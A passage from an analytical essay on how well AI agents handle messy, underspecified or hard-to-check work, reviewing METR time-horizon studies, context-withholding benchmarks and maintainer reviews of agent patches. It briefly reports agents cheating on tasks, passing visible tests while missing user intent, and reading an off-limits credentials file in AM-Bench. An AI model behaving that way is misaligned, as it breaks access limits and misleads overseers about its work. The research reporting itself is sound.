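The evidence that agents improve at the same rate on messier and less messy tasks is weaker than the evidence that they perform worse on messier ones. Both groups come from a suite with no task scoring above 8 for messiness, so the comparison is between tidy tasks and slightly less tidy ones. Equal gains in percentage points can also correspond to different gains in time horizon. Under the formula with β = 0.6, a rise from 40% to 80% takes 3.0 doublings of the horizon, and a rise from 5% to 45% takes 4.6. If the messier group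 started much lower, its horizon may have grown faster.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examines the same question using nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast, so horizons can differ greatly in length and still grow at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, however, grew much more slowly, doubling roughly every 20 months. METR expected all benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, but did not know whether that gap was a constant factor or a difference in growth rate.

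### Testing the score itself

Kwa and colleagues picked factors that they expected to matter to agents, and they describe the list as somewhat adversarially selected against the models of the time. This probably exaggerates the correlation, and it means the score may work less well for models released long before or after early 2025. For example, o1 may have done badly on tasks that required it to gather information, but a current agent may not have that weakness.

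The correlation between messiness and length has the opposite effect. The time-horizon curve is fitted first, without messiness, so its estimate of the effect of length includes some of the effect of messiness. In an ordinary linear regression, this two-step procedure multiplies the true slope by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two predictors. If r were 0.5, a measured slope of −8.1 points would correspond to a true one of −10.8. The time-horizon curve isn't linear, so this calculation is only a guide, but it shows that the published slope could be too small as well as too large.

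None of the 16 factors measures how much familiarity with a particular organisation helps, which is a more serious problem for the question of context. The closest factor, on gathering information, covers at most the context that can be discovered. Issue 11 from METR's own repository, which asked for comments in ten files, took an outsider about 18 times as long as a maintainer, yet its messiness score would be close to the suite's average. It gets three points because it was real work, maintainers graded it by hand, and the agent had no ready-made check, and perhaps a fourth if the issue left some of the maintainers' standards unstated.

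Email is a more familiar example. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI asks why people still write their own emails when most take far less than an hour. It answers that an AI model can write a good reply about a job offer but lacks the information to say whether the recipient wants the job or when they are free to talk. The model also can't follow up on a conversation it has no record of. Giving it access to a calendar is easy, but recording everyone's conversations would be much harder and would raise privacy problems. Most of these emails would get few messiness points, because nothing in the surroundings changes and there is no opponent or unusual constraint.

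Kwa and colleagues also deliberately made an HCAST task messier. The original task gives the agent nested folders and asks a question such as how many tasks the best agent completed "according to the AR report". In the messier version, they replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files meaningless names like "final". The new prompt didn't mention the AR report and just told the agent to find the answer in one of the files.

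| Version | Time for baseliners | o1's success rate | Success predicted from the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 minutes | 34% | 60% |
| Scrambled | 53 minutes | 50% | 43% |

The predictions in the last column use o1's 39-minute horizon and β = 0.6. People took more than twice as long on the scrambled version, so o1 should have done worse, but it did better.

A small piece of missing context explains this. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more broadly and found the report more often. The human baseliners probably had little trouble guessing what "AR" meant, but they depended on sensible folder names much more than o1 did.

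This result comes from one task and about a hundred runs in total. If the runs were split evenly, a difference of 16 percentage points is only about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it. Because the names and the prompt changed together, we also can't tell from this result what scrambled names alone would do to an agent. It is still a good reason to avoid rating difficulty by intuition, since the human labellers may have been judging what would bother a person.

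### Objections to the tasks' realism

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses the messiness analysis to challenge METR's headline figures. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Since Kwa and colleagues regard those tasks as closer to real work, Witkin thinks there is a strong case for making this their main result.

That low figure is partly due to length, however. The messier half contains more long tasks, and models did badly on long tasks of every kind. On messier tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points, so it must have reached at least 40%. The regression is a fairer measure of the effect of messiness, and it still shows a substantial penalty.

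Witkin also points out that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Of the 46 task families in METR's study, Witkin could identify 35. Eleven of these had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. This exposure could inflate overall scores and also exaggerate the effect of messiness. Public problems, such as puzzles from security competitions, are probably tidier than average, so models could do better on tidy tasks partly because they have seen the answers.

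Witkin argues that such errors may distort the trend in METR's graph, although the graph's defenders usually say they affect every measurement equally. The outsiders who timed the tasks often worked outside their speciality, and an expert might save far more time on a long task than on a short one. Expert times would then span a narrower range, and the graph would make progress look faster than it was.

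How much this error distorts the measured rate of progress depends on which task lengths it affects. Suppose tasks timed at one minute really take an expert one minute, tasks timed at eight hours really take two hours, and the error grows steadily in between. The range from one minute to eight hours contains 8.9 doublings, but only 6.9 would be real, so a doubling time of seven months would become nine. If instead the timings are right up to one hour and the whole error falls between one hour and eight, the three apparent doublings in that range shrink to one. Progress over that stretch, which includes most of 2025, would then have been a third as fast as it looked.

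In notes on the method that METR (2026) published in January, Thomas Kwa writes that an error that varies with task length should not change the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. But he also reports a point from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks had no human baseline, only an estimate, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The long-run trend therefore seems safer from Witkin's objection than the recent acceleration.

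A further objection is that developers can train models for tasks like these. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best on tasks that a program can grade, as these are. METR concedes in its notes that a gradable benchmark can avoid overestimating real-world performance only if it is more realistic than the laboratories' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the HCAST paper describes every task, and that most of those lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours are security puzzles or machine-learning engineering. A company that wanted a better score would therefore know which skills to train. This doesn't prove that any company has done so, but ordinary commercial training on the same skills would have a similar effect.

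METR's quality control may make its tasks even less like messy real work. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it also changed or removed tasks, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. Those are good reasons, but people at work also get confusing descriptions and have to deal with them.

### Cheap checks

A simpler alternative to messiness as a predictor of agent failure is how easily an agent can find out whether its work is right. Ryan Greenblatt argues for this in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. For software engineering (SWE) tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources and don't need new ideas, Greenblatt estimates that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer than on METR's suite. That put it between a month and several years of human work as of 1 March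 2026. Greenblatt had previously expected it to be about four times longer than on METR's suite. The horizon for 90% reliability is much shorter.

The agent writes or receives a set of tests and keeps changing its program until they pass. It may make many poor decisions on the way, but it can notice them and recover. Tests that are easy to run also help earlier, when the developer trains the model. Greenblatt tries to separate these two benefits by dividing tasks into those the agent can check for itself, those only the developer can check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. Performance seems to drop most when the agent can no longer check its own work.

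Greenblatt tested this on two software projects that would each take a person between 3 and 30 years. After an hour or two of human guidance, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. On an AI research problem that others had already optimised heavily, their progress amounted to between a few days and a little over a week of work. These are one person's estimates for projects that Redwood Research doesn't identify, so others can't check them.

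Greenblatt writes that the agents often made mistakes that were obvious even to a person who knew little about the project's current state. Those failures came from poor judgment, and more context about the project might not have prevented them.

Greenblatt also roughly estimates that horizons on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies seem to be two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that the gap isn't growing quickly. By the earlier conversion, that is the effect of about two or three extra points of messiness. A factor of 20 is equivalent to about eight points. If both guesses are right, horizons on METR's tasks are much closer to those on real work at an AI company than to those on the most checkable software. But AI companies may be unusually good at choosing and setting up work for agents, so the gap between METR's tasks and real work could be larger elsewhere.

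*MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, provides better-documented evidence. An agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The new program's output must exactly match the original's on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch thinks this would take a human engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is strictly a failure, but Epoch reasonably calls them near-perfect.

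Epoch AI released the full MirrorCode benchmark in June 2026 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reported that Opus 4.7 led at the time with 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Stronger models have come out since. Some of the success may come from memorisation, because the original programs are open source. But agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised, so Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the success.

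METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own suite because the tasks come with a precise, checkable specification, or because AI companies already train on similar tasks. The first reason is closely related to context. Epoch AI says that the old program, its documentation and the sample tests together "act as a precise specification" for the new program. The original developers had to decide how the program should handle every odd input, and the agent can discover each decision by running the old program, without needing to know why it was made.

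A check can therefore make up for context that the agent lacks. Under the limit on guessing, an agent that faced five hidden two-way choices had about a 3% chance of getting them all right. With unlimited use of a reliable check, it could try all 32 combinations. If the check also showed which part was wrong, it could settle the choices one at a time. The sympy maintainer's choice between a quick patch and a thorough repair has no such check, because both pass the tests.

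A check can only catch problems that it covers. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that pass the tests they can see but depart from what the user wanted. Its visible tests check each feature separately, and its hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. An agent that writes its own tests faces a similar risk, since it may misunderstand the request in the same way in both the code and the tests.

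Checkable projects are also easy to divide. A new programmer can pick one failing test, run the old program to see what should happen, fix the new program and leave. A long succession of such programmers could probably finish the job, although the code might be a mess. If so, these projects need very little context for their size. One that takes a person six months may require only a few days of sustained understanding at a time, so an agent's success on it wouldn't show that the agent could manage six months of connected decisions.

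A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data tested several of these ideas and found little support for them. GPT-5.4 explored each task's environment and graded it on about 25 properties, including whether the agent could easily check its score and whether known methods would suffice. The reanalysis again measured difficulty as observed success minus predicted success, averaged over four models: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The three properties that had seemed most promising in advance had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction from what was expected. In the wider set, only one property, whether known methods would suffice, was statistically significant, and it was barely so on just one of three metrics.

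This counts against any simple formula for predicting failure within METR's suite. It is much weaker evidence against the importance of easy checks in general, because a program can grade all of the tasks and nearly all involve software. Similarly, height might hardly predict scoring among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall, even though it matters in basketball. The newer models also failed few of the tasks, which leaves less variation to explain.

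Computer use fits neither theory well. In OSWorld, a benchmark of small jobs on a computer's screen, the median task takes a person about two minutes and a program can grade the result. Such tasks are neither very messy nor hard to check, yet in 2025 agents' time horizons on them were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. An agent that can't click accurately will fail even a tidy task, and the OSWorld paper reports that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined.

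The newest models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR better fits the theory that agents do worse when their work is hard to check, but missing context could also explain it. No program can check whether an evaluation is useful. But a designer would also need to know which questions METR cares about and what it has already tried, which its staff know from working there.

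## Experiments that withhold or supply context

An experiment can test the effect of missing context more directly by keeping the task fixed and changing only the information that the agent receives. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR and the correlations across tasks cannot show that missing context was the cause, because work that needs more context also differs in other ways.

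Some researchers remove information from a fully described task, while others add information that a task normally omits. Removing information should lower scores, since people and machines can only guess so much. The more useful result is how much the agent recovers by searching or asking. A higher score after information is added is better evidence that missing information was the obstacle.

### Shortened issues

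In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o to summarise each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified so abstractly that a coding agent could not solve the issue from the summary. They ran six models under three conditions. In the first, the agent got the full issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the second, it got only the summary. In the third, it got the summary and could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full issue and answered only from it. The code and tests were the same in all three.

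All six models did best with the full issue and worst with the summary alone. Letting the models question the user raised scores by up to 74% in relative terms over the summary alone. With the user's help, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B only 54%. Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the issues with the user's help, compared with roughly 50% with the full issue.

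The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, information an agent could have found by searching. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13% of the issues where it obtained the file locations and 5% of the others. Sonnet 4 solved 67% and 61%, respectively, and Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse on the issues where it had the locations. Because these comparisons are between different issues, they are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that stronger agents need less help with context they can find themselves.

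Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the summaries were vaguer than most real issues that annotators had marked as underspecified, which contained more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the bug. A developer who types a one-line request to an assistant may give as little detail as these summaries, but can usually answer questions. On the other hand, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled a gap with a confident and correct assumption, which would probably be harder to do with private code.

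### Shortened office tasks

Shorter instructions hurt performance on office work too. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built with professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and property brokers. The professionals had 14 years' experience on average and based the 1,320 tasks on their own work. A typical task comes with reference files, asks for a document or spreadsheet, and takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. On a public subset of 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the paper, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons.

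That is close to parity with experts, but each prompt contains the full context, and the benchmark excludes work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. Graders rated 89% of the tasks as well-specified.

To test the effect of withholding context, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter versions left out where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and details of the expected format. Graders rated GPT-5's work lower on these versions, and the model had particular trouble working out the missing context.

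The cuts removed three different kinds of context at once, so the result doesn't show which loss mattered most. A careful search could find the data, and an expert would probably know how to approach the problem, but an employer's preferred format might not be in any file. No professionals attempted the shortened tasks, so we also don't know how much worse a competent outsider would have done without the missing context.

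### Missing goals and missing rules

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed different kinds of information separately and used much newer models. They adapted 48 computer tasks, each with one complete version and six incomplete ones in which the goal, the inputs or the rules were either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete version calls for a precise line count, the ambiguous version calls for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what to produce.

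Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (a harness is the software that passes a model its instructions and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. Every run was scored against the complete version, even when the agent never saw the relevant part.

| Information given | Finished the work | Kept the rules | Did both | Estimate for "both" if questions were answered |
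|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not applicable |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Inputs ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Inputs missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The low score with a missing goal is almost inevitable, since an agent can hardly produce the right file if nobody says which one. In the last row, agents finished the work as often as they did with complete information, but every finished run broke a rule. For example, an agent might set the right permissions on a directory after reading a credentials file that was off limits. A benchmark that checked only the finished product would have shown no loss.

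Marking an agent down for breaking an unstated rule is a little unfair, though new employees also face unstated rules, and some would ask before opening a credentials file.

Removing information also changed which models did best. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna led with complete information but came fourth and fifth of the five models on average across the incomplete versions. Each run had a five-minute limit, so some agents may have failed because they ran out of time searching for a missing input. Even so, the best model for a fully described task may not be the best one for a vague request.

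### Whether agents ask

In the experiment with the simulated user, the prompt told agents that the user had hidden details and required them to ask. Without such a prompt, the models almost never asked anything. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which agents randomly received either a full issue or a summary and could choose whether to ask.

Under a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the summaries and 8% of the full issues. With strong encouragement to ask, it distinguished between the two fairly well, asking on 82% of the summaries and 3% of the full issues. Llama 3.1 70B, given the same encouragement, asked in nearly every case, whether or not information was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three instructions.

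Later models also vary widely in how often they ask for missing information. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks and gives agents an optional tool for questioning the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models for 100 sessions each on tasks of this kind, set in a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. An agent can sometimes succeed without the missing information, so the ideal rate may be below 100%. GPT-5.2's questions came 43% of the way through a session on average, by which time an agent may already have built on a wrong guess.

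By October 2026, agents still rarely asked questions. In AM-Bench, they asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete runs under three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% under the fourth. All five models ran in every harness, so the software around a model can greatly affect how often it asks.

Agents' questions in AM-Bench went unanswered, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with a missing goal. Each replaced run can add at most one success, so agents must have asked questions in at least 24% of the missing-goal runs. On tasks with missing rules, the success rate rose only to 3.2%. An agent can notice that it doesn't know what to produce, but it has no cue to ask about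 a rule it has never heard of.

Asking more questions doesn't always improve results. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on underspecified software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, while the burden on the user increased. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per issue when the prompt forced it to, and Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from four. Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked about what it couldn't find.

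### The right notes from earlier work

In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent, like a human maintainer, benefits from having fixed a related bug before. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 1,100 existing benchmark tasks, stored the records of its work, and followed links between issues and pull requests to find 376 related tasks. Five agents attempted these tasks with no notes, and again with a short summary of the most relevant earlier attempt.

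| Agent's model | Solved without notes | Solved with the relevant summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 16.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-5 | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 19.7% | 22.1% |

Every agent improved, but by less than three percentage points on average. This is a modest gain, given that in at least 113 of the 376 cases the same pull request had resolved both issues, so a good summary could nearly have revealed the answer. But the summaries described Sonnet 4.5's own attempts, which Zhu and colleagues did not filter for quality, and many of those attempts had presumably failed.

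A smaller experiment with Sonnet 4.5 on 99 of the tasks compared ways of supplying the notes. The agent solved 26 tasks with no notes and 34 with the right summary of an earlier attempt, which averaged 217 tokens (the word fragments that models read). It solved only 27 with the full record of the same attempt, which was about 25,600 tokens. When it had to choose summaries itself, it solved 22, fewer than with no notes. It found the right summary for only about 36% of the tasks.

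A difference of eight tasks out of 99 could be luck, since the agent ran once per task. The larger experiment also found a gain, though a smaller one on average, which makes a real benefit more likely.

Project-specific examples also help with style. *CL4SE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on over 13,000 samples from more than 30 open-source projects. Project-specific context raised one model's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human-written text, by 14.8% for describing code. Examples with explanations raised another model's success at writing code by 5.7%, and step-by-step guidance for reaching a decision improved code review by up to 33%.

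These are some of the best results for individual models, while the average improvement across all tasks was 24.7%. Hu and colleagues paired each type of context with a different task, so the percentages don't show which type is most useful. The project-specific result is the most relevant here, because an outsider can't guess the wording a project prefers. A few well-chosen examples often worked better than a larger number.

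### Advice that made no difference

Many developers now write down project context for agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file usually describes the repository's layout, the commands for running tests and any house conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such a file. Each agent worked with no file, with the developers' file, and with an AI-generated file.

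The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by 2 points, but neither difference was statistically significant. Generated files also made no significant difference on 300 tasks from SWE-bench. They raised the cost of a run by 20% to 23%, because agents read more files, ran more tests and reasoned for longer.

The agents followed the instructions. When the file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. But overviews of the repository didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner, presumably because they could find those files by searching.

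The experiment's design also made a benefit hard to detect. Many of the original issues were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite them as detailed specifications, and they designed the tests to accept any working solution. If an AGENTS.md file had told the agent to avoid a construction that the maintainers dislike, following that instruction would not have raised its score. The result is good evidence that these files don't help agents pass tests on well-described tasks, but it doesn't show whether maintainers would have preferred the code written with them.

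Evidence on cost is also mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study of OpenAI's Codex agents that found AGENTS.md files improved efficiency, but notes that the earlier study did not control for how the file's contents reached the agent.

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found just as little benefit from "skills", which are packages of instructions, templates and conventions for a type of work. They tested 98 public skills on ten tasks each, using four combinations of model and harness. Under each combination, they ran every task once with the skill and once without it, in identical environments. With the skills, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%, and the score didn't change in 69% of the 3,920 pairs of runs.

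Four skills helped significantly and two did significant harm. With 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about five would cross it by chance even if no skill had any effect, so those six results mean little on their own. The two largest effects are more convincing because they had the same sign in all four combinations. One was a gain of 17.7 points from a skill about configuring programs, which directed agents to a standard library called Viper. Agents used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill but only 20 of the 40 without it. Those that didn't use it often wrote their own code, which failed the checks.

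Most public skills contain general technical knowledge, which a model may already have from training, so these results provide little evidence about context in the narrow sense.

### Advice that misled

The other large effect was a loss of 17 points from a skill about asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits. Han and colleagues traced a different failure in more detail. A task told the agent to put four files in a folder called "ci". Without the skill for this task, the agent did so and passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a very similar template with a different location on its first line. With the skill, the agent followed the template and put its code in the wrong place, so it failed 14 of the checks even though the code itself may have been fine.

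Expert guidance had mixed effects in Xu, Lu and colleagues' *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a benchmark of 119 repairs to scientific software. For 91 of the repairs, the researchers could remove the scientific explanations, expert diagnoses and suggested repair strategies without changing the code, the symptoms or the hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 33 of the 91 without this material and 29 with it, while the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 15 without it and 21 with it.

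Chance could explain the results for both models, so they don't establish that weaker models need guidance or that it distracts stronger ones. The GPT model solved eight tasks only with the guidance and twelve only without it, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. For the DeepSeek model, the split was nine to three, which would occur by chance roughly one time in seven. Xu and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. When they read the GPT model's attempts, they found that guidance could supply a constraint that the code didn't reveal, but could also lead the agent to settle on an explanation before checking it.

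Added context seems to help most when it is short and relevant and the agent would otherwise have missed it. It makes little difference when the agent already knows it or could easily find it, or when the tests don't depend on it. A detailed example can do harm when it closely resembles the task but differs in one important respect.

### Learning on the job

People disagree about whether agents will soon close this gap. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI, argued in a 2025 essay that current models can't learn on the job as employees do. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next. Each new student has never played, and even good instructions are a poor substitute for practice.

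The usual reply is that an agent doesn't need to practise if it can look things up by reading long inputs, searching a company's records and saving notes for later. Kwa and colleagues make a version of this reply when they suggest that an agent capable of month-long tasks might learn a job as a new hire does.

The experiments support the reply in one respect. Claude Sonnet 4 got most of the way back to its full-issue score by questioning a user, with no further training, so an agent can use a fact within minutes of receiving it. If someone can supply the relevant facts, an agent's inability to learn permanently may not matter much for a short task.

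Patel's argument is better supported by experiments in which agents have to prepare or select their own instructions. The generated AGENTS.md files closely resemble the notes for the next saxophone student in his analogy, and they didn't help. Longer inputs didn't solve the problem either. With the full record of the right earlier task, agents solved one more task out of 99, compared with eight more with a short summary.

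Some of this looks like an engineering problem. Zhu and colleagues also tried commercial and open-source memory tools, which store past work and retrieve what seems relevant. Supermemory, the best of the tools with a reported success rate, solved 30.3% of the 99 tasks, about halfway between the rates with no notes and with the right summary. Another tool, LangMem, retrieved the relevant note for 73% of the tasks, about twice the rate of Sonnet 4.5 alone.

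None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and none followed an agent on one project for months, let alone the three years over which Zhou and Mockus saw developers improve. Patel's claim about long-term practice and METR's suggestion about onboarding are therefore largely untested.

For now, the reply to Patel is most convincing for facts that are written down somewhere, because better search and memory should help agents find them. It is much weaker for unwritten rules. An agent has no reason to search for a rule it doesn't suspect exists, and the AM-Bench agents hardly ever asked about one. Somebody has to correct the agent after it breaks such a rule, and make sure the agent sees the correction the next time the rule applies.

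## Passing tests versus satisfying the project's maintainers

Many of a software project's unwritten rules concern how a change is written rather than what it makes the program do. Maintainers may expect a new function to reuse existing code, come with tests and documentation, and resemble the code around it. A test suite that only runs the program misses most of this. Researchers can measure how much these standards matter by running tests on a patch (a set of edits to the code) and having a reviewer assess the same patch.

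### Fifteen patches and no merges

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes a small comparison of this kind, using 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen were from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three were from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. Maintainers had already fixed all of them, taking 20 minutes to four hours per issue and averaging 1.3 hours.

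Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue with basic tools for reading and editing files and running commands. It couldn't see the tests that came with the real fix, but the prompt told it to search the repository for anything the issue left unclear. METR read all 18 issues and judged that none required private knowledge, because both projects discuss their work in public and document it well.

The agent passed all of a maintainer's tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points), which is close to what its time horizon of about an hour would predict. METR staff then picked one attempt per issue at random and had time to review 15 of them by hand. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none could be merged without changes.

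| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Major parts without adequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other poor quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Linting is an automatic check for style and common mistakes. Every attempt had at least three of these problems, and nine had four or more. Most would be easy to fix individually, but a maintainer needs all of them fixed before merging.

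One of the stdlib-js issues was a request for a function that slices a string by grapheme clusters. A grapheme cluster is what a reader sees as one character, although the computer may store it in several pieces. A family emoji, for example, is several emoji joined together. The issue gave the function's name and arguments and linked to a related function. The maintainer's 26 tests covered empty strings, negative positions, Hindi and Chinese text, and emoji with different skin tones.

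The agent's function passed all the tests, and METR considered it functionally identical to the maintainer's. But the maintainer had used the library's existing function for counting grapheme clusters, while the agent wrote a new helper that found and counted the breaks between clusters. The agent also added type checks that the reviewer thought redundant. The attempt fell short on test coverage, documentation, formatting and general quality, and the reviewer estimated it would take 15 minutes to fix.

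In a task from hypothesis, the agent missed context that the tests did cover. The tool generates test data for a given type, and users can register their own recipe for generating it. A comment under the issue linked to the code for a similar case and suggested handling the new one "in much the same way". The agent's code ignored users' registered recipes and failed two tests. It would probably have passed if the agent had imitated the linked code closely.

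Some differences from the maintainer's version weren't mistakes. For another stdlib-js function, the agent's version returned the input array and the maintainer's returned nothing. The issue and the tests didn't establish which was right, and the reviewer wasn't sure.

METR estimated that the attempts would take an average of 42 minutes to repair, or 26 minutes for those that passed the tests. The second figure is about a third of the time maintainers needed to do the whole job. The estimates are very rough because the reviewers had not written the original fixes and worked by comparing them with the attempts.

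The sample is also small. If the true share of mergeable attempts were 18%, 15 failures in a row would still happen about one time in 20. The four attempts that passed the tests are even less informative, because four rejections would not be surprising even if nearly half of such attempts were mergeable. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, and a less demanding project might have accepted some of the work.

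### Maintainers reviewing blind

METR ran a larger study in March 2026, with maintainers as reviewers. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. These projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for those issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The oldest model was the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

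METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. The automatic checks that usually run on a pull request weren't available for such an old version of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them not to object to missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. This second exception favored the models, because inadequate tests had been the most common fault in the passing attempts of 2025.

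The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Most of the rejected patches can't have been far from mergeable, because the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way there on average. Reviewers disagree about details, and a project's standards may change.

METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of the human rate. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is

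34% ÷ 68% = 50%

An adjusted score of 100% would mean the maintainers accepted a model's work as often as the human patches. Test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

The models passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 issues. The maintainers would have merged a patch for about 21% of the issues, or a little over 30% after adjusting for noise in the reviews. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. So even after the adjustment, nearly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

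The true gap could be larger, because dividing by 68% assumes that reviewers never accept a patch that they ought to reject. Suppose they accept one bad patch in ten. If a share g of a model's patches deserve to be merged, the reviewers accept

0.68g + 0.1(1 − g)

Setting this equal to 0.34 gives a g of 41%, compared with METR's 50%. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. Its plausible range is about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score for a raw 34% between 62% and 42%. METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty.

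The human patches also had an advantage. Contributors usually revise their work after comments, and the study used their final versions, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore says that it isn't comparing humans and AI under equal conditions, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review.

### Is the gap growing?

As with messy tasks, forecasts depend on the trend as well as the level. In METR's data, the rate of acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error is 5.5 points, so if the true rates of increase were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 12.

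The result also depends on which data METR includes. Including only models that led the field at release reduces the difference to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The study is good evidence that a gap existed but weak evidence that it was widening.

### Bugs, breakage and bad style

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem or contained bugs that the tests had missed, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

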